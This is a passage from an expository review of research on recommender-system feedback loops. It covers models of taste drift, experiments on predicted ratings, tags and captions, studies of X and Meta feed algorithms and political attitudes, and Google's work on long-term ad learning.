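The result assumes that position sways people's choices and that training ignores this. The first assumption is well supported, but engineers can avoid the second by correcting for position. In a preliminary trial with simulated users, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data made users less alike and increased the value they got. Their measure of likeness compares users with one another, so it can be high even when each person's choices are varied, as when a thousand people follow the same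 varied playlist.

### Tastes that grow with exposure

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes move and worked out when they run away. A number μ represents a person's interest in an item, positive if she likes it and negative if she dislikes it. They call her interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. In the simplest version, each showing changes her interest according to

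μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

k sets how strongly a showing amplifies the interest she already has, and b is a constant amount added at each showing. Suppose b is 0 and k is 0.1. After ten showings, an interest of 1 has grown to 2.6 and an interest of −1 has fallen to −2.6. If k is −0.1 instead, they shrink to 0.35 and −0.35. In general, when k is positive, interest moves away from the balance point, −b/k, without limit unless it starts exactly there. When k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. The two-topic example is the case where k is 0 and b is 0.02 or −0.02.

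The researchers also simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. For some items, a click raised her interest and passing the item over lowered it, while for the others the effects were reversed. One recommender had exact data on her current interests and always showed the five items that interested her most. Her interests drifted faster under it than under two bandit algorithms, which had to learn her interests by trial, and drifted most slowly under random recommendations. Every recommender except the random one soon showed only the five items that exposure reinforced most. The accurate recommender did not plan ahead, so accuracy about her current interests was enough to speed up the drift.

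Adding a little noise to the accurate recommender sped up the drift further, because random picks sometimes included items with a stronger effect on tastes. Adding more noise slowed the drift. Steadily adding new items stopped the drift under the bandit algorithms, but not under the accurate recommender, which kept recommending the same favourites.

The model treats items as independent, so enjoying one jazz track has no effect on interest in the next. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, from Harvard and Facebook, objected in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) that real recommenders generalise from one item to similar ones. They modelled matrix factorisation, a common method that scores items much as X does in retrieval and turns each score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item.

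The main assumption Kalimeris and colleagues make is that users like a high-scoring item somewhat more than the system predicts, and a low-scoring item somewhat less. The system corrects the error by raising its estimate for the high-scoring item. But the user's true liking depends on that estimate, so it rises too, and the estimate is again too low. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process can settle only if the user has no tastes at all, and that any departure from that state grows. In simulations that started from real ratings of films and songs, items gradually separated into those the user was almost certain to like and those the user was almost certain not to.

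The researchers describe this drift as slight, but it is large in many of their simulations. At a typical setting, their formula implies that an item with a predicted 62% chance of a like has a true chance of 79%, and an item predicted at 38% has a true chance of 21%. The model also defines taste as dependent on the system's estimate, so if the system raised an estimate by mistake, the user's liking would rise too. The proof depends mainly on this assumption, which the researchers did not test on people.

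Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make a related assumption called biased assimilation: people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent a person's taste p and an item q as arrows of length 1. Her affinity for the item is p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After she consumes the item, her new taste points in the direction of

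p + η(p·q)q

where η sets how impressionable she is. Suppose η is 0.1 and her taste starts at 60 degrees from the item, an affinity of 0.5. If the system shows her nothing else, her affinity rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty.

In this model, a recommender can achieve high engagement by repeatedly showing a person any item she likes even slightly, because her taste will shift toward it. High engagement would therefore be poor evidence that the system had discovered what she originally liked. If many people start with tastes close to the same item, their tastes all converge on it, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

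Always showing a person the item closest to her original taste still shifts that taste, unless the item matches it exactly. Dean and Morgenstern show that a random mixture of items in the right proportions can keep her taste roughly where it began, because the items pull it in different directions and the pulls balance. The method requires a varied enough catalogue and a person who becomes less impressionable over time. The result is theoretical, and Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom would push her taste away from the items she is shown.

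### Facebook's downranking test

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment with real users of Facebook's video recommender, using videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. They selected people for whom such videos had averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For one group of about 37,000, they multiplied these videos' ranking scores by 0.1. A control group of the same size kept the usual scores.

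Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer borderline videos than the control group. The first group's overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by "up to 2%". *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), Facebook's summary for a general audience, gave the increase as 2%. Neither account includes a margin of error.

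Cutting some scores by 90% increased interactions, so the ranking had not already maximised them. The system may have formed too narrow an estimate of these users' tastes and stopped learning what else they would like. The users may also have become bored. A more mundane explanation is that people watch such videos but hesitate to like or comment on them where friends might notice, so almost any replacement would get more interactions.

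The experiment did not measure tastes before or after, so it can't show that the recommender had strengthened anyone's liking for borderline videos or that the change weakened it.

### Tastes that need time and then wear out

Boredom looked fairly harmless in the two-topic example, because the system switched to gardening once cooking had lost its appeal. Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto considers tastes that also take time to develop. His *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarises a 2026 model in which enjoyment first rises with familiarity, as people learn to appreciate a style, and then falls as they tire of it. He draws this curve from psychological research on how people respond to art.

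A platform that judges music by its early results will drop an unfamiliar style too soon. Suppose a familiar style gives a listener 5 units of enjoyment per play, while a new one gives her 2 on the first play and 1 more each time until it levels off at 8. After six plays, the new style would have given her 27 units and the familiar one 30, so a platform that ended its test there would drop the new style. After ten plays, the totals would be 59 and 50. Knight points out that platforms usually run such tests for weeks or months, while tastes in music develop over years. A recommender that had tried early hip-hop on disco fans in 1978 would probably have measured low engagement and stopped promoting it.

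Longer tests would solve only part of the problem, because a platform may also mistake familiarity for quality. If it treats engagement as a fixed property of the music, it will overplay whatever is doing well and then correctly predict the boredom this causes. Its forecasts would score very well on every standard measure while its listeners grew less satisfied. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, since the platform never sees the evidence that would correct its assumption.

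Knight finds that moderate errors in prediction can make listeners better off in the long run, because the platform plays overplayed music less and unfamiliar music more. Too many errors, however, produce bad recommendations. He also argues that a larger catalogue makes the problem worse, because a platform can rotate among more items of the same familiar kind. Simulations by Jiang and colleagues partly support this. A larger fixed catalogue sped up the drift under an accurate recommender, but slowed it under the bandit algorithms, which spent longer exploring.

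These results depend on enjoyment rising and then falling, and on the platform considering only the short term. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) makes clear that the model uses no data on subscribers. A platform could also add variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes. Salvador also describes tests of a Spotify podcast recommender designed to suggest shows outside people's habits. Spotify reported that it raised listening outside those habits by up to 5.4% and the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. People will evidently try unfamiliar podcasts when a service offers them, but Spotify did not test whether its usual recommendations had made anyone bored. Knight proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with ones made by human curators, and tracking listeners' responses at different levels of exposure.

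### Creators who compete for engagement

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who respond to the ranking while users' tastes stay fixed. Creators compete to be the one whose post the platform recommends. Each chooses how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as clickbait headlines or deliberately offensive language. Both increase engagement, but tricks take less effort. Quality makes a post better for the user and tricks make it worse, and a user won't open a post worth less to her than whatever else she could be doing.

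Suppose a post made with no effort is worth 1 to a reader. Each unit of quality adds 1 to its value, each unit of gaming subtracts 1, and a unit of either adds 1 to engagement. A creator who invests 3 units in quality can add 4 units of gaming before readers stop opening the post. The post scores 7 for engagement but is worth nothing to the reader. A rival who avoids gaming would need 7 units of quality to match that score, which would take much more effort.

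Higher quality therefore leaves room for more gaming, so the model predicts that the two will tend to appear together. Immorlica and colleagues found this correlation in a set of tweets from Milli and colleagues' research. The finding supports one of the model's predictions, but the correlation could also arise because skilled writers are good at both.

The model's other results are theoretical. Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. In the example, if the platform chose posts at random, creators would gain nothing from tricks, so readers would get plain posts worth 1. Once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, though platforms usually can't observe quality directly. Making tricks require more effort can also lower average quality. If creators need both tricks and quality to win, making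 tricks harder makes competing harder, and they cut back on both.

These results assume that users can judge a post accurately before they open it, but clickbait works largely because they can't. If users often misjudged posts, creators could use more tricks without investing in quality to make up for it, and the correlation might weaken or disappear.

### Measuring the whole loop

The drift models depend on people continuing to engage with what a system shows them. Some researchers test recommenders with automated accounts that follow every suggestion, and these accounts tend to reach increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content by other routes, such as links from other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West use a simple simulation to explain the difference.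 Real people pass over extreme content they don't enjoy, and the recommender can then learn to show them less of it. An automated account that accepts everything gives the recommender no such feedback.

To show that a loop changes real people, researchers need to measure what people engage with, what they see and what they think. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, reviewed the evidence that each of these affects the next. They found some support for every link, though the effects were often small and depended on the setting. They knew of no study that had measured the whole loop in real users of a recommender. Findings from separate studies can't simply be combined, because the studies may measure different things. For example, one study might measure how partisan a feed is and another how people feel about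 immigration, and a link from partisan feeds to partisan clicks would not connect the two.

Stray and colleagues propose using the same measures in a series of experiments on one platform. For example, to study violent extremism on a video site, researchers would score every video for extremity. They could use a browser extension to add artificial engagement with extreme videos and see how the recommendations changed. They could then add extreme videos to people's feeds and survey those people about their views. The remaining effect, of people's views on what they click, is the hardest to test because researchers would have to change those views deliberately, which is difficult and may be unethical.

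## Experiments on whether recommendations change tastes and opinions

In the models of drift, what people see changes what they like. Researchers have tested this assumption on people in two ways. Some change a single detail on a screen, such as a predicted rating, and measure the response within the hour. Others change people's social media feeds for days or months and then ask them about politics.

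### Predicted ratings

Many services have shown a prediction beside an item, such as "we think you would give this film four stars", and later asked for the person's own rating. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested whether the prediction affects the rating. They asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, to rate films again. Users mostly repeated their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction. When the site showed a false prediction one star above or below the earlier rating, the new ratings tended to move the same way. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, said in a press release, republished by innovations-report as *Good ratings gone bad*, that as far as they knew nobody had studied the question before.

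People who rate a film again have to remember how much they liked it, and a false prediction may just fill a gap in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, avoided this problem by showing people something new. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most also saw a prediction of their rating, supposedly from a recommender system. The researchers had made it up, and it was always either 1.5 or 4.5.

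They also varied the timing of the prediction and the description of the system. Some people read that the system was still in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

| When people saw the prediction | Description of the system | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | Ordinary | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
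| After the episode | Ordinary | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode | In early development | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. The difference of 0.25 for the system in early development could easily be due to chance. So people gave more weight to a prediction they had reason to trust, unlike in some psychology experiments on anchoring, where even a number from a spinning wheel sways their estimates.

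The timing of the prediction helps show whether it changed people's enjoyment or only their ratings. People who saw the prediction after the episode had already enjoyed the show or been bored by it, yet their ratings moved about as much as those of people who saw it beforehand. The simplest explanation is that the prediction influenced how people turned a vague impression into a number. However, each group had only about thirty people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate extra effect on enjoyment.

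In the second experiment, 197 people watched shows that a working recommender had chosen for them from their earlier ratings. Some saw its true prediction, and others saw one that was 1.5 stars too high or too low. People who saw an inflated prediction rated the show 0.40 stars higher than those who saw the true one, and people who saw a deflated prediction rated it 0.12 stars lower. Seeing the true prediction rather than none made no difference to ratings. In a third experiment, which used jokes, ratings rose steadily with the size of the distortion.

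Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that consumers' preferences are malleable. They draw on a common view in behavioural economics that people often have no settled preference until somebody asks for one, and then construct it from whatever information is available. If so, participants may have had no true rating of the sitcom to report. But a changed answer is still not a preference shift in the strict sense, which is a change over time in how a person ranks the same options. To detect one, researchers would have to ask people to choose between the same shows some weeks later, without showing them a prediction.

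Even if predicted ratings change only the ratings people give, and not their tastes, the system still trains on those ratings. Suppose a system predicts 4 stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise rate 3, and each star of error moves her rating by 0.2, roughly as in these experiments. She rates the film 3.2, so the measured error is 0.8 stars instead of 1, and training on her rating makes the system slightly overestimate how much she likes such films. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting the ratings afterwards is very difficult, probably because the size of the effect varies between users and between items. Some designs of the rating screen reduced the bias while ratings were being collected.

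### Prices and purchases

In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), Adomavicius and the same colleagues showed people predicted ratings for digital songs and asked how much they would pay, which is a more serious answer than a star rating. Each extra star raised the price people named by 10% to 15%, according to Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), a news item from the researchers' university. At that rate, someone who would pay 80 cents for a song shown with three stars would pay about 90 cents for the same song shown with four.

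A buyer who has not heard a song can reasonably treat a high predicted rating as information about it, and so pay more without any change in her taste. To test this explanation, the researchers required people to listen to a sample of every song before naming a price. The ratings still affected the prices. Lack of information therefore probably can't explain the whole effect, though a sample doesn't show whether someone will still like a song after many plays.

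The university suggested in a news item that people may be building playlists of music they would not have liked offline. The experiments measured only what participants would pay for a song on one occasion, so they can't support such a broad claim about what people later listen to.

In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) found much weaker influence when people had time to listen and made real purchases. They gave 1,107 people, nearly all of them university students, a budget of €1.98 to buy up to two of ten American hits from the 1960s that hardly any of them knew. A control group saw only the songs. Others also saw star ratings, download counts, or a recommendation for a second song based on what earlier buyers of their first song had bought. Participants spent an average of almost 17 minutes on the site.

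None of these three signals noticeably changed which songs people bought, although people listened to more songs when they could see signs of other people's choices. The layout mattered more. A song's sales depended on its place on the screen and on whether the songs appeared in a grid or in a scrolling list that showed three at a time. The researchers suggest that recommendations work mostly as shortcuts, which people need less when they can easily examine every option.

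That explanation is plausible, but another difference between the experiments could account for some of the disagreement. The stars in the song shop were accurate, since the researchers based them on what the control group had bought. Accurate stars mostly point people to songs they would have liked anyway. Similarly, the accurate predictions for television shows made no difference to ratings. Participants in the song shop also couldn't keep unspent money, so they had to choose which songs to take without deciding how much a song was worth to them.

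A recommendation can also affect choices by making people aware of an item or by telling them something about it. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) planned a field experiment on MovieLens to separate these effects by randomly varying which films each user was shown and which the site recommended. They later reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* that recommendations increased viewing by more than exposure alone would. They also asked users what they expected of films they hadn't seen, and found that recommendations changed those expectations, which helped explain what people watched. On that site, at least, recommendations influenced people partly through their beliefs, so behaviour could change without any change in taste.

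### Suggested tags and captions

Experiments on tagging films and web pages suggest that people often use tags they would not have chosen unprompted.

Sen, Lam and colleagues (2006), in *Tagging, Communities, Vocabulary, Evolution*, added tags to MovieLens and divided its users into four groups. One group saw no tags from other people, and the others saw tags that the site selected in different ways, including by popularity and by a recommendation algorithm. The groups developed different vocabularies. Some used more factual tags, such as an actor's name, and others used more tags that were opinions or private reminders. People who had seen more of other users' tags before adding their first one followed them more closely.

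Suchanek, Vojnović and Gunawardena (2008), in *Social Tags*, studied more than 4,000 people who tagged web pages and concluded that people may have applied roughly a third of the tags only because the site suggested them. Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 people would tag a photograph #sunset unprompted and that a suggestion persuades 15 more. A third of the resulting 45 tags come from the suggestion, but the next model trains on all 45 as if people had chosen them unprompted. If it then suggests the tag more often, the suggestions inflate the tag's popularity further.

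Predictive text has a similar effect on captions. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) compared captions that people wrote for photographs with and without next-word suggestions from their keyboard. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. Someone who writes "a train at a station" instead of "an old red steam train leaving a station" probably noticed the same train either way, but the suggestions made one description easier to write. Like the tagging studies, this experiment measured behaviour at the moment of the suggestion, and it gives no reason to think that anyone came to prefer shorter, more predictable captions.

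### Turning X's algorithm on

A feed can influence people over a much longer period, so it might change their political opinions even if these seem harder to move than a sitcom rating. If it does, the reason may be that it ranks posts by predicted engagement. Other choices by the platform could also be responsible, such as adding posts from strangers or demoting links to newspapers. Or any feed might have the same effect, simply because people spend an hour a day reading it. An experiment can identify the cause only if the groups it compares differ in just one of these respects.

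*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of the feed that X offered in 2023. The For You tab used X's algorithm, while the Following tab showed only posts from followed accounts, in chronological order. The researchers needed no help from X because users could switch between the tabs themselves.

The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, so some people in each original group had to switch and others did not. They paid participants a small sum to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always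 or most of the time.

This design amounts to two experiments. The first measures the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. The second measures the effect of turning it off for the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement or, for the political attitudes, more conservative answers.

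| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | 95% interval | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.02 |
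| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | about −0.04 to 0.03 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. The interval for partisanship and affective polarisation is calculated here from the published P-value. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

These effects are small by the usual standards of social science, but not trivial for seven weeks on one app. Of the people who turned the algorithm on, 41% then had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The interval for that difference runs from 2 to 13 percentage points, so its size is quite uncertain. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small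 to compare the groups reliably.

People's opinions on issues in the news changed, but their partisanship did not. The interval for partisanship and polarisation excludes an effect even half as large as the effect on attitudes. The researchers suggest that partisan identity is harder to change over such a short period.

### What the X experiment can blame

To see what had changed in people's feeds, Gauthier and colleagues paid some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. A language model classified the posts. On average, conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts outnumbered them in both, at 32.0% and 33.0%.

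The change in who was posting was much larger. Posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3% and posts by entertainment accounts from 42.4% to 51.6%. People's opinions might therefore have shifted because they read more posts by conservative activists, less ordinary news, or both. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert comments, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher in the Faculty of Political Science and Sociology at the Complutense University of Madrid, emphasised the loss of news, arguing that the algorithm silences traditional media and that more radical voices fill the gap.

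The engagement objective is an obvious possible cause. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, almost five times as many as the average post in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes highly engaging political content, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. He said that the shift could be to the left in a different country or period. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

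The experiment compared two complete products. The algorithmic feed differed in its ranking formula, its use of posts from strangers and any other adjustments X had made, and the researchers say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. To isolate the effect of the engagement objective, they would have needed a third feed that drew on the same pool of posts but ranked them by something else. Because both groups used X throughout, the study largely rules out the mere presence of a feed as the explanation. But turning the algorithm on also increased use, so extra time on the app may have contributed to the effects.

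The outcomes are mostly opinions. The question about policy priorities comes closest to measuring preferences, because participants ranked a fixed list of policy areas. But the information they had also changed. Someone who spends seven weeks reading about rising prices may rank inflation higher because she now believes it is worse, even if she cares about prices, crime and immigration as much as before.

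### Why turning it off did nothing

People who left the algorithm didn't move back to the left, as they should have if it had pushed them to the right and its influence faded without it. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect, because this part of the experiment had three times as many people. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for all attitudes combined, which excludes a reversal of −0.12.

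Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They suggest that the algorithm introduces people to conservative activists, whose posts also appear in the chronological feed once people follow them. Data on the accounts that 2,387 participants followed fit this explanation. Turning the algorithm on led participants to follow conservative activists more, by 0.18 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.32), and had no significant effect on how much they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Turning it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

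The researchers also checked what people would have seen if they had switched back to the chronological feed. After seven weeks on the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for them than for users who had stayed on it, although the interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. The estimate amounts to a 60% increase. The two groups showed no such difference before the experiment.

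Among people who had long used the algorithmic feed and stayed on it, 41.0% had a negative view of Zelensky, compared with 40.9% of those who had just switched to it and 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who had just switched also had views on Trump and policy priorities close to those of established users. This is what one would expect if seven weeks were enough for most of the algorithm's effect and established users had felt it long before the study.

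Still, the people who had chosen the chronological feed were not typical users, since X makes the algorithmic feed the default and they had deliberately switched away from it. They were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers weighted the groups to match on such traits, but they acknowledge that a trait they did not measure, such as a desire for control, might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. If so, established users of the algorithm may have been less open to its influence from the start.

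Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release on the study, said that the effects "persist even after users return to a chronological feed". The experiment didn't follow anyone from a chronological feed to the algorithm and back. The people who turned the algorithm on kept it on until the final survey, and the people who turned it off had used it for an unknown time before. A direct test would turn the algorithm on for a group of chronological users, turn it off again for half of them after seven weeks, and survey everyone later in the year. If the accounts people follow are the cause, removing the newly followed accounts from some people's feeds should partly reverse the change in their opinions.

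### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The asymmetry matters because the best-known earlier experiment only turned algorithms off. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) reports an experiment that Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran with Meta around the 2020 American election. They randomly moved some consenting users to chronological feeds for three months and left the others on the usual algorithm. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part.

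Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Yet the researchers detected no effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other important attitudes.

These results agree with those for people who turned off X's algorithm. They show that removing an algorithm for three months does not reverse any effect it has already had on opinions, but they don't rule out such an effect. As on X, the two feeds differed in the whole ranking system, so even a clear effect would not have isolated the effect of the engagement objective. The study measured both opinions and behaviour, and only behaviour changed.

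Bagchi and colleagues challenged the study in a letter to the journal *Science*, *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (2024), because Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. They found that the share of news from untrustworthy sources in Facebook users' feeds fell while the measures were in force. For part of the study, the chronological feed was therefore compared with an unusually restrained algorithm, and readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

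Guess and colleagues stood by their findings. They had compared the feeds as Meta ran them during the study, and their paper had cautioned that a different algorithm or period could give different results. Both groups lived through the same election, so the temporary measures did not undermine the random assignment, and the comparison is valid for those months. But if the measures made the algorithmic feed milder, they probably also made the two feeds more alike, which would make a null result weaker evidence about Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary year. Gauthier and colleagues mention a wider problem, which also affects their own experiment on X, that platforms can change their algorithms during any study without telling the researchers.

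The two studies also disagree less than the headlines suggest. Neither found an effect on affective polarisation. X's algorithm changed opinions about particular events and priorities, which may be easier to change than the broad attitudes at the centre of the Meta study. The effects may also differ because X carries more political content than Facebook.

Other experiments have removed the feed altogether. According to Gauthier and colleagues, paying people to deactivate Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivation before the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These experiments measure the effect of the whole platform, including friends, groups and advertisements. Their results are consistent with the accounts people follow mattering more than the order of their posts, because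 deactivation is the only one of these treatments that removes those accounts from view. They are also consistent with people having more time for other things.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, built their own video site to have more control. It looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, people watched videos about a political issue, such as gun control or the minimum wage, and chose what to watch next from a list of recommendations. The researchers gave some people a balanced list and others one that favoured a particular side or became steadily more slanted as they went on.

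This design controls what the system recommends but lets people choose what to watch, so the researchers could measure how recommendations affected people's viewing and, through it, their opinions. Across more than 130,000 recommendations, they found only limited effects on attitudes to the policies and no consistent pattern of polarisation. They argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who claim that recommendation algorithms polarise people.

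That seems fair for effects within a single sitting. A system that could radicalise a typical viewer in an afternoon would probably have produced some detectable effect in an experiment of this size. But the experiments are much weaker evidence about slow changes. On X, people had seven weeks to find and follow new accounts, but their attitudes moved by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The part of such an effect that occurs in one evening would be far too small to detect, and Liu and colleagues point out that there are practical limits to the effects academic experiments can find. Most participants were also probably typical viewers, so the averages could hide a strong effect on a few susceptible people.

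The experiments isolate the effect of political slant in recommendations. They don't test the effect of optimizing for engagement, because the researchers chose the slant themselves instead of leaving it to an algorithm designed to maximize clicks. They measured policy opinions and video choices, but not changes in taste, such as a greater liking for political videos in general.

### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

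Researchers can also leave a platform's algorithm running and change only where one kind of post appears in the feed. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed on X before it appeared on the screen. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, such as political violence. The extension moved those posts down the feed for some people and up for others, while control groups kept the original order.

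The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. They rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about 2 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up about 2 points colder. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using the feed.

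A change of 2 points is small, but the researchers compare it to the average change in American affective polarisation over about three years. It also occurred in people who had long used X's algorithm, so past exposure evidently had not fixed their feelings, which complicates the explanation of the null results from turning algorithms off. Switching to a chronological feed may instead have changed too many things at once. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed contained less uncivil language but more politics, and the effects may have cancelled out.

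The experiment shows that the amount of hostility in a feed affects people's feelings towards their opponents. Because the posts came from X's own selection, it does not show that ranking by engagement puts the hostility there. The evidence for that comes chiefly from Milli and colleagues' comparison of Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. Together, the two findings might suggest that ranking by engagement makes people dislike their opponents, but affective polarisation did not change when Gauthier and colleagues tested this directly by turning on X's algorithm. The ordinary difference in hostility between X's two feeds may be much smaller than the one Piccardi and colleagues created, or some other feature of the algorithmic feed, such as its extra entertainment, may have offset the effect of the hostility.

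## What click-optimised advertising does to buyers

Advertisers pay to change what people do, but most of the ways an advertisement can lead to a purchase don't involve a new want.

An advertisement for a light tent can inform a camper who wants a tent under two kilograms and didn't know that one existed. It can prompt someone who has meant to replace her torn tent for months to act on that want. It can create a want in someone who had no interest in camping and now prefers a weekend in a tent to one in a hotel. It can also change how people respond to later advertisements. If the tent leaks, its buyer will probably be slower to click on the next offer.

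A seller's log records the same sale whether the advertisement informed the buyer, reminded her or gave her a new interest. Economists disagreed about which effect matters most long before online advertising existed. Sahni and Zhang (2020) trace one view to George Stigler and Lester Telser, who thought that advertising gives buyers useful information and makes markets more efficient. Nicholas Kaldor and John Kenneth Galbraith doubted that buyers learn much of relevance from it. Sales figures can't settle the dispute. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that purchases may rise because people find things more easily or because advertisers persuade them to buy things they don't need.

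### How Google separated learning from the immediate effect

Google has directly measured how advertisements affect people's willingness to click on later ones. Its researchers call a decline in this willingness "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

Both are hard to detect in an ordinary experiment. If Google puts more advertisements on a page, the click rate for each one may fall at once, because the extra ones are less relevant. Any further drop as people grow wary over the next three months will be much smaller, and seasonal changes or other updates to the system can easily hide it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to detect these slower effects.

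One way to measure what people learn from advertisements is to end an experiment with a period in which everyone gets the same treatment. Researchers randomly divide browsers into two groups using cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. For months, one group sees the usual advertisements and the other sees an altered selection. Then both groups see the usual advertisements, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people learned earlier.

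This design produces no result until the experiment ends. To track learning during the experiment, the researchers added a third group, drawn anew each day from browsers that normally see the usual advertisements. People in this group see the altered selection for that day only. The table gives invented click-through rates for day 60 of such an experiment.

| Group | Advertisements today | Advertisements over the previous weeks | CTR |
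|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual | Usual | 4.0% |
| Drawn afresh each day | Altered | Usual | 3.4% |
| Long-term | Altered | Altered | 3.2% |

Comparing the control group with the long-term group would show a fall of 20%. The middle row separates this fall into two parts. The drop from 4.0% to 3.4% is the immediate effect of the changed selection. The further drop from 3.4% to 3.2%, or about 6%, is learning, because the middle-row and long-term groups see the same kind of page today and differ only in what they saw before.

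Hohnhold and colleagues used the method on ten changes to the number of advertisements or to their ranking. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The researchers could describe all ten curves reasonably well with a single learning rate:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the learning rate. For example, if the final change is −10% and half of it has occurred after 30 days, the change will be −7.5% after 60 days.

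People learned from the advertisements they had already seen or clicked, becoming more willing to click on later ones if those advertisements were good and less willing if they were poor. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this research, measures an advertisement's quality by its relevance and the standard of the page it leads to.

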